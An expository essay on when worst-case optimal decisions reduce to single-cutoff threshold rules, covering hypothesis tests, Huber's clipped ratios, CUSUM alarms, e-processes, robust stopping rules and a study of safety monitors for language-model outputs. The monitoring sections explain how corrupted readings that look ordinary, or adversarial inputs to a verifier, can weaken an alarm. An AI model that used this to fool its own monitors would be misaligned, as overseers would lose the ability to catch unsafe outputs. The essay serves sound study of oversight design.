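# When worst-case optimal oversight reduces to threshold rules, and whether AI oversight should use them

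## What is a threshold rule, and what does worst-case optimal mean?

A threshold rule changes its decision only when one number crosses a fixed value. A doctor who treats every patient whose probability of disease exceeds 10 per cent follows one, and so does a bank that reports every cash deposit above a fixed sum. Such rules ignore almost everything else about a case. The doctor treats a patient at 11 per cent the same as one at 90 per cent, but differently from one at 9 per cent. Even so, when researchers in statistics, control engineering and economics have searched among rules of any complexity for the one with the best worst-case performance, they have often found a threshold rule. Their results bear on artificial intelligence (AI) because current AI laws and company safety policies already contain thresholds, written by people who cannot be sure how the systems will behave. But the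 results depend on certain conditions, and they support an AI threshold only where those conditions hold.

Threshold rules take two forms. The first sorts cases using a *score*, the number on which the decision depends (such as a risk estimate, a test result, or the amount of computing power used), and a *cutoff*, the value at which the decision changes. The second sets a *limit* on someone else's choices, leaving them free up to a fixed point and permitting nothing beyond it. For example, an employee may spend up to 500 a month on equipment without asking, but no more. Economists call the party that sets the limit the *principal* and the better-informed party that acts under it the *agent*.

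A *trigger* starts a duty or a review but forbids nothing by itself, although it can look like a limit on paper. The bank's customer may deposit any amount, but the bank has to file a report above the fixed sum. If the number is set too low, a limit blocks useful work, whereas a trigger produces unnecessary reports.

### A cutoff from ordinary cost reasoning

It takes no worst-case thinking to arrive at a cutoff. Suppose an overseer can review an action before it takes effect. The review costs 50 and prevents a harm of 10,000. If the harm has probability p, skipping the review costs 10,000p on average, so the review is worth its price when

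10,000p > 50, that is, when p > 0.005.

Medicine has a general version of this calculation, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as

cutoff = 1 / (1 + B/H),

where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the net harm of treating one who does not. In the review example B is 9,950 (the harm avoided, less the price of the review) and H is 50, which gives 1/200, or 0.005 again. Evidence comes in degrees and the decision is to act or not to act, as *Rational decision making in medicine* points out, so the answer has to flip somewhere along the scale. It flips only once because the advantage of reviewing grows steadily with p.

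The formula treats the probability and the size of the outcome as independent, an assumption that Djulbegovic and colleagues show fails for a large class of clinical problems. It can also fail for an overseer. If an action has only a 0.001 chance of going wrong but would then do harm of 100,000, the expected harm is 100 and a review is worthwhile, even though the probability is well below the cutoff. Scoring actions by expected harm instead of probability, with a cutoff at 50, fixes this.

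### Worst cases and regrets

Now suppose the overseer estimates the probability of harm at q but believes only that the true probability lies between q and 4q. That range is an *ambiguity set*, the set of all models, data distributions or preferences that the decision-maker treats as possible, without any view on which are likelier. A review still costs 50 whatever the true probability, while skipping it has a worst-case expected cost of 10,000 × 4q. An overseer who guards against the worst case therefore reviews when 40,000q > 50, or when the estimate exceeds 0.00125. This cutoff is a quarter of its old value, but the rule is still a threshold rule. *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility*, a technical note on medical decisions, describes the same behaviour in general terms. A doctor who reasons from the worst case acts on the highest probability of illness that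 the doctor considers possible.

Doubt can favour stepping in or holding back, depending on what is in doubt. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, found that a doctor who is averse to ambiguity is more willing to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous, but less willing when the effects of the treatment are. The same applies to an overseer. Suppose the probability p is certain but the review may catch as little as half of the harm. The worst-case expected loss is then 50 + 5,000p with review and 10,000p without it, so the cutoff for reviewing rises from 0.005 to 0.01.

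The overseer must judge how large the ambiguity set should be, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. If the true probability could be a thousand times the estimate, the worst-case cutoff drops to five in a million and the overseer reviews nearly everything. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor call this over-robustification in *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021). A set that is too small gives no protection, but one that is too large yields a rule that works badly under regular conditions. A harder problem, which the econometrician Charles Manski stresses in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), is that decision theory assumes the decision-maker can list every state of the world that might occur, so a worst-case guarantee covers only the states on that list.

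"Best in the worst case" also has more than one meaning. Write w(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s. The *maximin rule* picks the action whose lowest payoff over the ambiguity set is highest:

choose a to maximise min over s of w(a, s).

*Regret* is the payoff lost compared with the best choice had the truth been known. The *minimax-regret rule* picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

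choose a to minimise max over s of [ best payoff available in s − w(a, s) ].

The two can differ sharply. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives the example of an investor choosing among stocks whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs.

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 25 | 23 | **23** | 71 |
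| B | 49 | 70 | 2 | 2 | **26** |
| C | 4 | 96 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| D | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22 | 27 |

Maximin selects A, which has the largest regret of the four. A's worst payoff is one point higher than D's, but A pays 51 less than D in the second scenario. Minimax regret selects B. But if a fifth stock that pays 0, 100 and 0 is added, B's largest regret rises to 30 while D's stays at 27, so the investor switches from B to D because of a stock that nobody buys. Denœux considers this a convincing argument against the criterion. Manski's earlier *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) disputes that immunity to irrelevant options is a virtue in itself. It also criticises maximin on practical grounds, because the rule ignores the results of a randomised trial, whatever they are, when a planner has to use them to choose treatments. For example, when a new treatment competes with a familiar one, the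 new treatment is terrible in the worst state, so any rule that might ever adopt it does worse in that state than a rule that never does.

The minimax-regret rule does use the trial, and it is also a cutoff. According to *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice* (Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2025), a planner who weighs both mistakes equally adopts the new treatment whenever it has the higher average outcome in the trial. A planner who weighs the loss from adopting a harmful treatment K times as heavily as the loss from passing up a better one adopts only if the new treatment's average is higher by a margin that depends on K. The conventional 5 per cent significance test implies a K of 102.4, a weighting that few people who use the test would defend.

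In the review example, the criteria all give threshold rules, but with different thresholds. If the true probability is between q and 4q, the largest regret is 50 − 10,000q for reviewing and 40,000q − 50 for skipping. These are equal at q = 0.002, so an overseer who must answer yes or no and wants to minimize the largest regret reviews when q is above 0.002. The maximin overseer starts reviewing at 0.00125.

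A *saddle point* is the standard tool for proving that a rule is worst-case optimal. It consists of a rule and a worst case that are best replies to each other. With L(d, s) for the loss of rule d in state s, the pair (d\*, s\*) is a saddle point if

L(d\*, s) ≤ L(d\*, s\*) ≤ L(d, s\*)

for every state s in the ambiguity set and every rule d. On the left, no state is worse for d\* than s\*. On the right, no rule does better than d\* when s\* is the truth. Any rival rule therefore loses at least L(d, s\*) in its own worst case, which is no less than d\* ever loses. For the overseer, s\* is "the true probability is 4q" and d\* is the cutoff at 0.00125.

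In *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Hartline (2026) applies the same argument to a pricing example. A seller knows only that a buyer's value for an item lies between 1 and h. A seller who posts a price of 1 earns 1 whatever the buyer's value, and no price earns more if that value is exactly 1, so a price of 1 is the maximin rule. But if h = 10, the seller can forgo up to 9, which happens when the buyer's value is 10. The minimax-regret rule limits this loss to h/e, about 3.7, but the seller must draw the price at random, since some problems have no saddle point among deterministic yes-or-no rules.

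Saddle points also help to explain why robust rules are often no more complicated than ordinary ones. At a saddle point, the robust rule is an ordinary optimal rule for the worst-case model. In hypothesis testing, that model is the least favourable pair, the two distributions in the ambiguity set that are hardest to tell apart.

### When the best test is a cutoff

So far the score has been a probability that somebody handed to the overseer. More often the overseer has raw evidence x, say the output of a monitoring tool, and has to decide whether it came from harmless behaviour (with density p₀) or harmful behaviour (with density p₁). Many rules could map x to an alarm. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed which of them is best. Fix the false-alarm rate at α. The *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states that the highest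 detection rate belongs to the rule

raise the alarm if p₁(x)/p₀(x) > k, and do not if p₁(x)/p₀(x) < k,

with k chosen so that false alarms occur at rate α. Cases that fall exactly on k may need a coin toss to bring the rate to α. The ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x), the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the evidence is of harm than of harmlessness.

*Weak-Star Compactness and the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* (Hanel, 2025) gives the full proof, which compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that has no more false alarms. Where the rule raises the alarm more often than the rival, p₁ is at least k times p₀, and where it raises the alarm less often, p₁ is at most k times p₀. Summed over all x, the gain in detections is therefore at least k times the difference in false alarms, which is never negative. The rule uses its allowed false alarms first where each one brings the most detections.

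The lemma delivers a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, which an overseer can compute only by knowing both distributions. A cutoff on the raw score needs something more, the *monotone likelihood ratio* condition. Let θ stand for how dangerous the behaviour really is and T(x) for the score. The condition requires that for every pair θ < θ′ the ratio

p_θ′(x) / p_θ(x)

never falls as T(x) rises. Higher scores must always point the same way.

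The condition holds if scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for harmless behaviour and on some positive number for harmful behaviour. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the best rule raises the alarm above 1.645. It catches 26 per cent of harmful cases if their centre is 1 and 64 per cent if it is 2. The cutoff is the same in both cases, so the overseer need not know how dangerous the harmful behaviour is. The condition fails if harmful behaviour has the same average score as harmless behaviour but twice the spread, because very low scores then indicate harm as strongly as very high ones. The single cutoff at 1.645 catches 21 per cent of harmful cases, while a rule with two cutoffs, at −1.96 and 1.96, catches 33 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. The condition would still fail if the harmful cases had a higher average but kept their larger spread, because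 extremely low scores would still point to harm.

Where the condition does hold, the *Karlin-Rubin theorem* applies. For testing θ ≤ θ₀ against θ > θ₀, the rule

raise the alarm if T(x) > k

has the highest detection rate at every θ above θ₀ among all rules whose false-alarm rate never exceeds α. That "never" is already a worst-case requirement: the size of a test, Armstrong and colleagues note, is its maximum risk over all the harmless possibilities. Under the monotone condition the alarm rate rises with θ, so the worst harmless case sits at the boundary θ₀ and the overseer has only that one case to check.

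*The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (Karlin and Rubin, 1956) gives a stronger result. If one action is better below θ₀ and the other is better above it, then whatever the exact losses, for every rule there is a cutoff rule whose expected loss is no higher at any θ. An overseer who wants to minimise the average loss, the worst loss or the worst regret therefore needs to consider only cutoff rules.

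### Two origins of a threshold

All the cutoffs above come from a one-dimensional trade-off. A single number ranks the cases, and the reasons for acting get stronger as it increases, so the best decision switches only once, from not acting to acting. Such a threshold would be optimal even for someone who trusted the model completely. Uncertainty about the model only changes where the threshold is.

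Other thresholds arise from uncertainty. *Procurement without Priors* (2025) recounts the history of one such problem, in which a regulator pays a firm for a project without knowing the firm's true costs. If the regulator has a trusted model, the optimal policy is a continuum of contracts, each sharing costs with the firm at a different rate. William Rogerson studied a much simpler menu, in which the firm chooses either a fixed price or reimbursement of its costs. A single cutoff then separates the firms efficient enough to prefer the fixed price from the rest. In one standard case, this menu achieves three quarters of what the optimal one does. Daniel Garrett then showed that Rogerson's menu is the best robust menu if the regulator does not know the firm's technology for cutting costs. The additional contracts in the optimal menu improve on it by exploiting details of the model, so they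 are of no use to a regulator who cannot vouch for those details. Hartline cites a similar result by Gabriel Carroll. A seller who knows how buyers value each of several goods, but not how those values are correlated, gets the best guaranteed revenue by selling the goods separately.

Arguments of this second kind need care, because a simple rule may be only one of several optimal rules. In *Robust Procurement* (2025), buying the same quantity from every type of firm attains the best possible guarantee, but so does a continuum of other policies. *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (2025) presents two contracts with the same worst-case payoff, but the more intricate one has a higher payoff in some other situations. To show that robustness *requires* a threshold, one has to show that every finer rule does strictly worse in some case within the ambiguity set. When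 rules tie, the choice between them depends on other considerations, such as how easily people can communicate or compute each rule. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) treats those considerations as a separate argument for simplicity, with no obvious connection to worst-case guarantees.

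## Why do worst-case tests and alarms end in a single cutoff?

The Neyman-Pearson lemma requires known distributions for safe and unsafe behaviour, but in practice some readings come from neither. If the overseer multiplies the likelihood ratios of several independent readings and compares the product with a cutoff, one faulty reading with a ratio close to zero or infinity can determine the result. *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) derives the best test when a fraction of the readings may be arbitrary, which still compares a score with a cutoff but calculates the score differently.

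### From corrupted readings to a clipped ratio

Write P₀ and P₁ for the safe and unsafe distributions, and r(x) for the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x). Huber let a share ε of the readings come from any source at all. The ambiguity set for safe behaviour then contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)P₀ + εH,

where H can be anything, and the set for unsafe behaviour contains the same mixtures built on P₁. The overseer wants the test with the lowest error rates in the worst case over both sets.

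To find the least favourable pair, start with one reading and an alarm that goes off when r(x) > λ. Safe behaviour causes the most false alarms when every corrupted reading lands in the alarm region, which makes the false-alarm rate

(1 − ε)P₀(r > λ) + ε.

A safe distribution Q₀ can reach this rate for every useful λ only by placing all its corrupted readings where r is highest. Huber's Q₀ has density (1 − ε)p₀ where r is below c″ and a density of (1 − ε)p₁/c″ where r is at least c″, with c″ set so that the extra mass over (1 − ε)p₀ equals ε. The unsafe distribution Q₁ places all its corrupted readings where r is lowest, so they look safe. Its density is (1 − ε)c′p₀ where r is at most some low value c′, and (1 − ε)p₁ elsewhere.

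Dividing one density by the other gives

q₁(x)/q₀(x) = c″ if r(x) ≥ c″, c′ if r(x) ≤ c′, and r(x) in between.

The likelihood ratio of Q₁ to Q₀ is the original likelihood ratio, clipped at two values. No safe distribution in the set makes a high clipped ratio more likely than Q₀ does, and no unsafe one makes a low clipped ratio more likely than Q₁ does. With several readings, the same is true of the product of their clipped ratios. Fauß and colleagues point out that independent draws from Q₀ or Q₁ are already the worst case, so dependence among corrupted readings doesn't make the problem harder. The overseer then has to choose between two known distributions, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies. The minimax test multiplies the clipped ratios of all the readings and raises the alarm if the product exceeds a single cutoff.

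For example, suppose the clip levels are 1/5 and 5, and the cutoff is 20. Nine readings each favour "unsafe" by 2 to 1, and a tenth, corrupted reading favours "safe" by 10,000 to 1.

| | Nine good readings | Corrupted reading | Product | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 512 | 1/10,000 | 0.05 | No |
| With clipping | 512 | 1/5 | 102 | Yes |

The clipped test would still raise the alarm after a second corrupted reading, which would lower the product to 20.5, but not after a third. No single reading can raise the alarm by itself, because each multiplies the product by at most 5.

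The clip levels depend on ε and on how far apart the two distributions are. If scores follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for safe behaviour and 2 for unsafe behaviour, clip levels of 1/5 and 5 are right for ε = 7.4 per cent. Clipping the ratio is then equivalent to raising every score below 0.2 to 0.2 and lowering every score above 1.8 to 1.8. The test adds up the adjusted scores and compares the total with a cutoff. On clean readings from unsafe behaviour, clipping reduces the average growth in the logarithm of the product from 2 to 1.02 per reading, so the overseer needs roughly twice as many readings to gather the same evidence.

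In the example, a reading of 10,000 to 1 does exactly as much damage as one of 5 to 1, so a corrupted reading doesn't have to be extreme to do the most damage. Fauß and colleagues show that the worst corrupted readings lie in the same range as the clean ones and imitate the opposite hypothesis. Their example is a defective sensor that hovers around a small negative value. Data close to the worst case can therefore look ordinary, and an overseer may not be able to remove the corruption by deleting outliers.

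No test helps when ε is large enough, either. As ε grows, the two clip levels move towards each other, and once they meet at 1, no reading counts as evidence either way. This happens at ε = 41 per cent for bell curves two standard deviations apart and at 28 per cent for curves one standard deviation apart. The two distributions set this limit, so a better test cannot raise it.

### The condition for a least favourable pair

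Q₀ is the worst distribution for false alarms and Q₁ is the worst for misses, at every cutoff and for any number of readings. Not every ambiguity set contains such a pair. Suppose an overseer believes that safe readings are low, medium and high in proportions of either 90, 0 and 10 per cent or 70, 30 and 0 per cent. If only high readings raise the alarm, the 90-0-10 distribution gives more false alarms. If medium readings raise it too, the 70-30-0 distribution gives more. The worst case depends on the cutoff, so the overseer cannot fix the worst case first and then choose the cutoff.

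Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found a general condition under which a pair exists. For any event A, let w(A) be the highest probability that a distribution in the set gives to A. The set has to contain every distribution that respects these upper limits, and the limits have to satisfy

w(A or B) + w(A and B) ≤ w(A) + w(B)

for all events A and B. Mathematicians call such a w a *2-alternating capacity*. The inequality guarantees that when one event lies inside another, some distribution in the set reaches the upper limit for both at once. The alarm regions of a cutoff rule are nested in just this way, because a higher cutoff gives a smaller region, so one distribution can be the worst for all of them. In the example with three kinds of reading, the missing distribution is 70-20-10. It respects all the limits and gives the most false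 alarms under both rules, but the overseer's set leaves it out.

Huber's sets satisfy the condition. For them, w(A) is (1 − ε)P(A) + ε for every nonempty event A. The statistician Andreas Buja remarks that this function describes the whole set and is easier to work with. Huber and Strassen added that their condition is "in a certain sense also necessary", and Bednarski (1982) made one such sense precise by showing that if a set always yields a pair that is hardest to tell apart (a least favourable pair), a 2-alternating capacity generates the set. According to Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, a pair that is least favourable for one reading at every cutoff is least favourable for any number of readings, so it is enough to look for the pair for a single reading.

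### Ambiguity sets without a pair

Huber and Strassen wrote in 1973 that all the sets of distributions in customary use met their condition, but many newer sets do not. A popular choice today is the set of all distributions within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions) of a nominal model. This suits a model that is slightly wrong everywhere better than one that is badly wrong for a few readings. But such sets contain no pair of distributions that is worst for all cutoffs and sample sizes, and Fauß and colleagues list several other divergences with the same problem.

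For a single reading, the overseer can still find a minimax rule, but it must be randomised, so for some readings it sets only a probability of raising the alarm. This rule does not extend to several readings, because multiplying likelihood ratios loses the information in the randomisation. For many readings, Gül (2026) derives a weaker substitute in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*, for several kinds of divergence. The overseer averages the log-likelihood ratios of a suitable pair of distributions and compares the average with a cutoff. This guarantees how fast the error rates shrink as readings accumulate, but not how large they are after ten readings. Gül also proves that an earlier, widely summarised construction by Anand Dabak and Don Johnson lacks this asymptotic guarantee.

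Worst-case design is harder with a third hypothesis, which an overseer may need to tell apart safe behaviour, unsafe behaviour and a broken monitor. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Joint Detection and Estimation* (2026) explains that no set of distributions is then the most similar by every measure. The least favourable distributions depend on how heavily the overseer weighs each kind of mistake, so changing the weights means redoing the whole design.

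Even where a pair exists, the test depends on an accurate value of ε. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) constructs a pair of distributions with only three possible readings for which the clipped test fails if ε is slightly underestimated. As readings accumulate, its false-alarm rate and miss rate come to add up to 1, which an overseer could achieve by ignoring the data. Overestimating ε is safer, but a tiny increase can raise the number of readings required by more than any constant factor. These examples were designed to be difficult. The paper also shows that an adversary who sees all the readings before choosing which to corrupt is hardly more powerful than one who corrupts them blindly at a slightly higher rate.

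### Alarms over time

So far the behaviour has been either safe throughout or unsafe throughout. But when a monitor runs for months, behaviour may start out safe and become unsafe at an unknown moment. Multiplying all the ratios from the beginning then works badly. Suppose each safe reading favours "safe" by 2 to 1 and each unsafe reading favours "unsafe" by 2 to 1. After 100 safe readings the product is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and it takes 105 unsafe readings to raise it above 20.

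E. S. Page proposed a remedy for factory quality control in 1954, the cumulative sum or *CUSUM*. It updates a score W after each reading,

Wₙ₊₁ = max(0, Wₙ + log r(xₙ₊₁)), starting from W₀ = 0,

and raises the alarm when W reaches a cutoff b. The score never falls below zero, so a long safe record earns no credit that later unsafe readings would have to use up. In the example, with b = log 20, the alarm goes off after five unsafe readings. An older method, Walter Shewhart's control chart, compares each new reading with a fixed limit and ignores the past. It is simpler but slow to notice small changes, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain.

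Page found the CUSUM by intuition, and proofs of its optimality came later. An alarm that runs forever will almost certainly go off falsely at some point, so the usual constraint is on the average time until a false alarm. Gary Lorden proposed judging the delay after a change by its worst case:

worst-case delay = the largest value, over every time of change and every possible history before it, of the expected delay given that history.

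Lorden showed that the CUSUM minimises this delay in the limit of very rare false alarms. George Moustakides then proved that it does so exactly, for any permitted rate of false alarms, if the readings are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known. The worst history is one that leaves W at zero just before the change.

When false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly log(T)/D, where T is the average number of readings until a false alarm and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the distribution after the change from the distribution before it. With one false alarm per 10,000 readings, a one-standard-deviation shift in the average score takes about 18 readings to detect, and a shift a tenth that size takes about 1,800. Allowing only one false alarm per million readings increases both delays by half.

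Lorden's criterion is pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible history. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder one, which takes the worst time of change but averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred. Under Pollak's criterion, the CUSUM is optimal only in the limit. A similar rule, the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, comes within a constant of the smallest possible delay. It updates its score by Rₙ₊₁ = (1 + Rₙ) × r(xₙ₊₁). Changing the definition of the worst case therefore changes the score that the overseer should track, but both rules raise the alarm at a single cutoff.

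All this assumes that the overseer knows both distributions. Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, replaced each of them with an ambiguity set. They looked for the alarm with the smallest worst-case delay over both sets that also keeps false alarms rare for every distribution in the set before the change. Their theorem needs a pair, one distribution from each set, with log-likelihood ratio L*, such that for every number t

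- no distribution in the "before" set makes L* ≥ t more likely than the pair's "before" distribution does;
- no distribution in the "after" set makes L* ≥ t less likely than the pair's "after" distribution does.

The condition is a version of Huber's, and sets that satisfy Huber and Strassen's condition also satisfy it. The theorem also requires L* to be continuous, and any event with positive probability under some distribution in the "before" set must have positive probability under the pair's "before" distribution. If these conditions hold, the ordinary CUSUM with L* in place of log r is exactly minimax. For a contaminated stream of readings, L* is the clipped log ratio, so no single reading can raise W by more than a fixed amount.

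The robust alarm is slower than one designed for the true distributions. Suppose scores average 0 before the change and at least 1 after it, with standard deviation 1. The least favourable pair then has averages of 0 and 1. If the average jumps to 3 and false alarms are rare, the formula of Unnikrishnan and colleagues gives a delay at most 1.8 times that of a CUSUM designed for a jump to 3. An alarm that instead estimates the new distribution from the data while monitoring matches the best possible delay as false alarms become rare. But the robust CUSUM needs far less computation, and in the simulations it did better for some parameter values at moderate false-alarm rates.

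### E-values and e-processes

The CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur. An overseer may instead want to limit the probability that a false alarm *ever* occurs, even when someone checks the evidence after every reading and may stop at any time. E-values provide this protection, while ordinary tests with a fixed number of readings do not.

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, the null here being that behaviour is safe. It resembles the winnings of a gambler who stakes 1 against the null at odds that are fair or worse. If the null is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so an e-value of 20 is surprising. The likelihood ratio is the simplest example, because its average under P₀ is 1. An *e-process* is a running version, a sequence of numbers that gives an e-value at whatever moment the observer decides to stop,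 even if the decision depends on the readings so far. The cutoff comes from a 1939 inequality of Jean Ville:

the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α when the null is true.

An overseer who will accept a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore sets the cutoff at 20.

Huber's clipped ratio averages exactly 1 under Q₀ and no more than 1 under every other distribution in the safe set, so the running product of clipped ratios is an e-process for the whole set. The cutoff of 20 in the ten-reading example therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. Huber had not explained how to choose cutoffs for a target false-alarm rate. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) does so by building e-processes of this kind. Their guarantee holds even if an adversary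 adapts the corruption to earlier readings, but it doesn't cover how quickly the alarm detects unsafe behaviour. If behaviour turns unsafe only after a long safe period, an e-process that has meanwhile shrunk to almost nothing takes a long time to recover, a problem the CUSUM avoids.

E-processes also help when the overseer can describe safe behaviour but not unsafe behaviour. "Unsafe" then means everything outside the safe set, including distributions that barely differ from it, so no useful least favourable pair exists. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a procedure for this case when readings fall into a fixed number of categories. After each reading, the procedure estimates the current distribution from past readings, divides the estimate by the nominal safe distribution, clips this ratio at two levels that depend on the estimate, and multiplies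 the result into a running product. It raises the alarm when the product reaches 1/α. For very small α, the expected time to an alarm matches that of a test designed with advance knowledge of the unsafe distribution.

Saha and Ramdas object that minimax tests waste power when the unsafe behaviour is easier to spot than the worst case. Their adaptive procedure does not optimise for the worst case, but it still ends in a single cutoff. It loses some evidence because it has to learn as it goes. With three categories and 1,000 readings, its running product can fall short of the informed test's by a factor of about 500,000, averaged on the log scale. That loss is comparatively small if the informed test gains evidence at a rate of 0.1 per reading on the log scale, because its own product has then reached e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

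### A single cutoff on language-model outputs

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) empirically compares a simple cutoff with an e-process for monitoring large language models (LLMs). As a model produces its output, a second model, the verifier, estimates at each step the probability that the output is safe or correct. The simple monitor raises the alarm the first time this estimate falls below a cutoff λ, which is the same at every step.

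They chose λ from a set of labelled examples in two ways. Conformal risk control (CRC) keeps the false-alarm rate below a target on average over possible sets of examples. With 99 safe examples and a target of 5 per cent, for instance, it picks the highest λ that flags no more than four of them. The stricter method uses an upper confidence bound (UCB) on the false-alarm rate to keep it below the target for all but a small fraction of possible sets.

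The rival monitors were two versions of the e-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in 2025. It trains a separate classifier for each step to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are for bad outputs than for good ones. The "anytime" version treats this ratio as an e-process and uses Ville's cutoff of 1/α. The "PAC" version (for "probably approximately correct") uses additional examples to set a less cautious cutoff. All four monitors therefore end in a cutoff, and the experiment compares a raw score with an elaborate one.

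The tests covered three datasets:

- MATH, a set of mathematics problems, which Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly 90 per cent of the time and the much weaker Mistral-7B 26 per cent of the time, with a verifier trained to check individual steps of a solution;
- Anthropic's Red Teaming data, conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model, with the general-purpose safety classifier Llama Guard as verifier;
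- FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, with a verifier trained on that dataset to detect harm word by word.

Three of the four monitors kept false alarms within their targets throughout. The anytime e-valuator, which had the strongest theoretical guarantee, exceeded its targets of 5 and 10 per cent on Mistral's solutions. Its guarantee relies on Ville's inequality, which holds for the true ratio, but the monitor used only an estimate of that ratio.

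No monitor caught the most bad outputs on every dataset. On MATH, the anytime e-valuator caught the most at low false-alarm targets, but it raised more false alarms than those targets allowed. The PAC e-valuator and UCB caught about the same number there, and CRC caught more than UCB. The PAC e-valuator caught the most on Red Teaming, and the simple monitors caught the most on FineHarm. Detection depended more on the verifier than on the monitor. The monitors caught nearly all bad outputs on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for the task, but fewer than 80 per cent on Red Teaming. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the MATH verifier with a signal that was already available, the probabilities Mistral assigned to its own words, detection at a 30 per cent false-alarm target fell from over 90 per cent to around 50.

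The simple monitors were clearly faster. On MATH they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, much earlier than the e-valuators did. Part of this gap may come from how the experiment measured delay, because each monitor's average covers only the bad outputs it caught. A monitor that catches the obvious cases early and misses the hard ones will look fast. Still, the simple monitors were also faster on FineHarm, where they caught the most. With the simple monitors, an overseer can also calibrate λ to limit missed detections instead of false alarms, which the e-valuators don't allow.

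Schirmer and colleagues state two limitations. The monitor is only as good as its signal, and it inherits the verifier's blind spots, overhead and any weakness to adversarial inputs. It also ignores the order of the scores. A verifier's estimates may drift systematically as an output gets longer, and a separate cutoff for each step might then work better.

The results show that a simple monitor can compete with a sophisticated one on these datasets, but not that it is minimax. Schirmer and colleagues define no ambiguity set and prove nothing about the worst case. Their rule also lacks the clipping in Huber's, so one very low score is enough to raise the alarm, and a single corrupted reading can cause a false alarm. Their guarantees assume that the labelled examples and the outputs in use come from the same distribution, in no particular order. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference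 for Large Language Models*, doubts that this holds for deployed systems, because users adapt to earlier answers and developers update the models. Xie would use a CUSUM-type alarm to detect changes in the distribution of the scores. When that alarm goes off, the overseer may have to recalibrate the cutoff.

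## When should an overseer step in if its model of the system may be wrong?

An overseer who hears an alarm still has to decide whether to step in. Waiting may let a small problem grow, but stepping in too early wastes work that would have ended well. The value of waiting also depends on what the overseer will do later. The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*, in which a system moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state and the overseer's action.

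### A job that can go wrong

Suppose an automated system is working on a long job, and its condition is good, shaky or bad. Each hour the overseer either waits or takes over the job. A finished job is worth 100, a failed job 0, and a takeover 60. The table shows the estimated probabilities for the next hour if the overseer waits, and the resulting value of waiting.

| Condition | Finishes | Fails | Gets worse | Value of waiting (estimate) | Value of waiting (worst case) |
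|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0% | 50% | 84 | 70 |
| Shaky | 50% | 20% | 30% | 68 | 58 |
| Bad | 40% | 60% | – | 40 | 30 |

The overseer works backwards from the bad state, where waiting is worth 40 and taking over is worth 60. In the shaky state, waiting is worth 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 68, because the overseer would take over if the state turned bad. The best policy is therefore to wait until the state is bad. But suppose that in every state, failure could be up to 10 percentage points more likely than estimated, and finishing less likely by the same amount. Waiting in the shaky state is then worth only 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58 in the worst case, so an overseer who guards against this takes over in the shaky state.

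Both calculations use the Bellman equation. Write V(i) for the value of being in state i, R for the payoff from stepping in, r(i) for the payoff from one more period of operation and β for the weight on the next period. If U(i) is the ambiguity set for the probabilities of moving out of state i, the robust version is

V(i) = max { R, r(i) + β × min over p in U(i) of Σⱼ p(j)V(j) }.

In the example, r(i) is 0, β is 1, and finishing and failing are final states worth 100 and 0. The ordinary equation uses a single known p instead of the minimum.

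The solution is a cutoff if R is the same in every state and waiting is worth less in worse states, because once stepping in is better, it stays better in every worse state. *Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions for this for a machine that wears out. The reward for running the machine must not rise as its state worsens, and for every level m, the probability of being at m or worse in the next period must not fall as the current state worsens. Zhu and colleagues prove that the robust policy is then a cutoff if the ambiguity set contains all distributions within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the estimates. The overseer needs only the worst distribution for one state at a time, so it doesn't matter here that such sets have no least favourable pair for hypothesis tests. The result also holds for sets that put a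 lower and an upper bound on each probability, if the bounds follow the same ordering.

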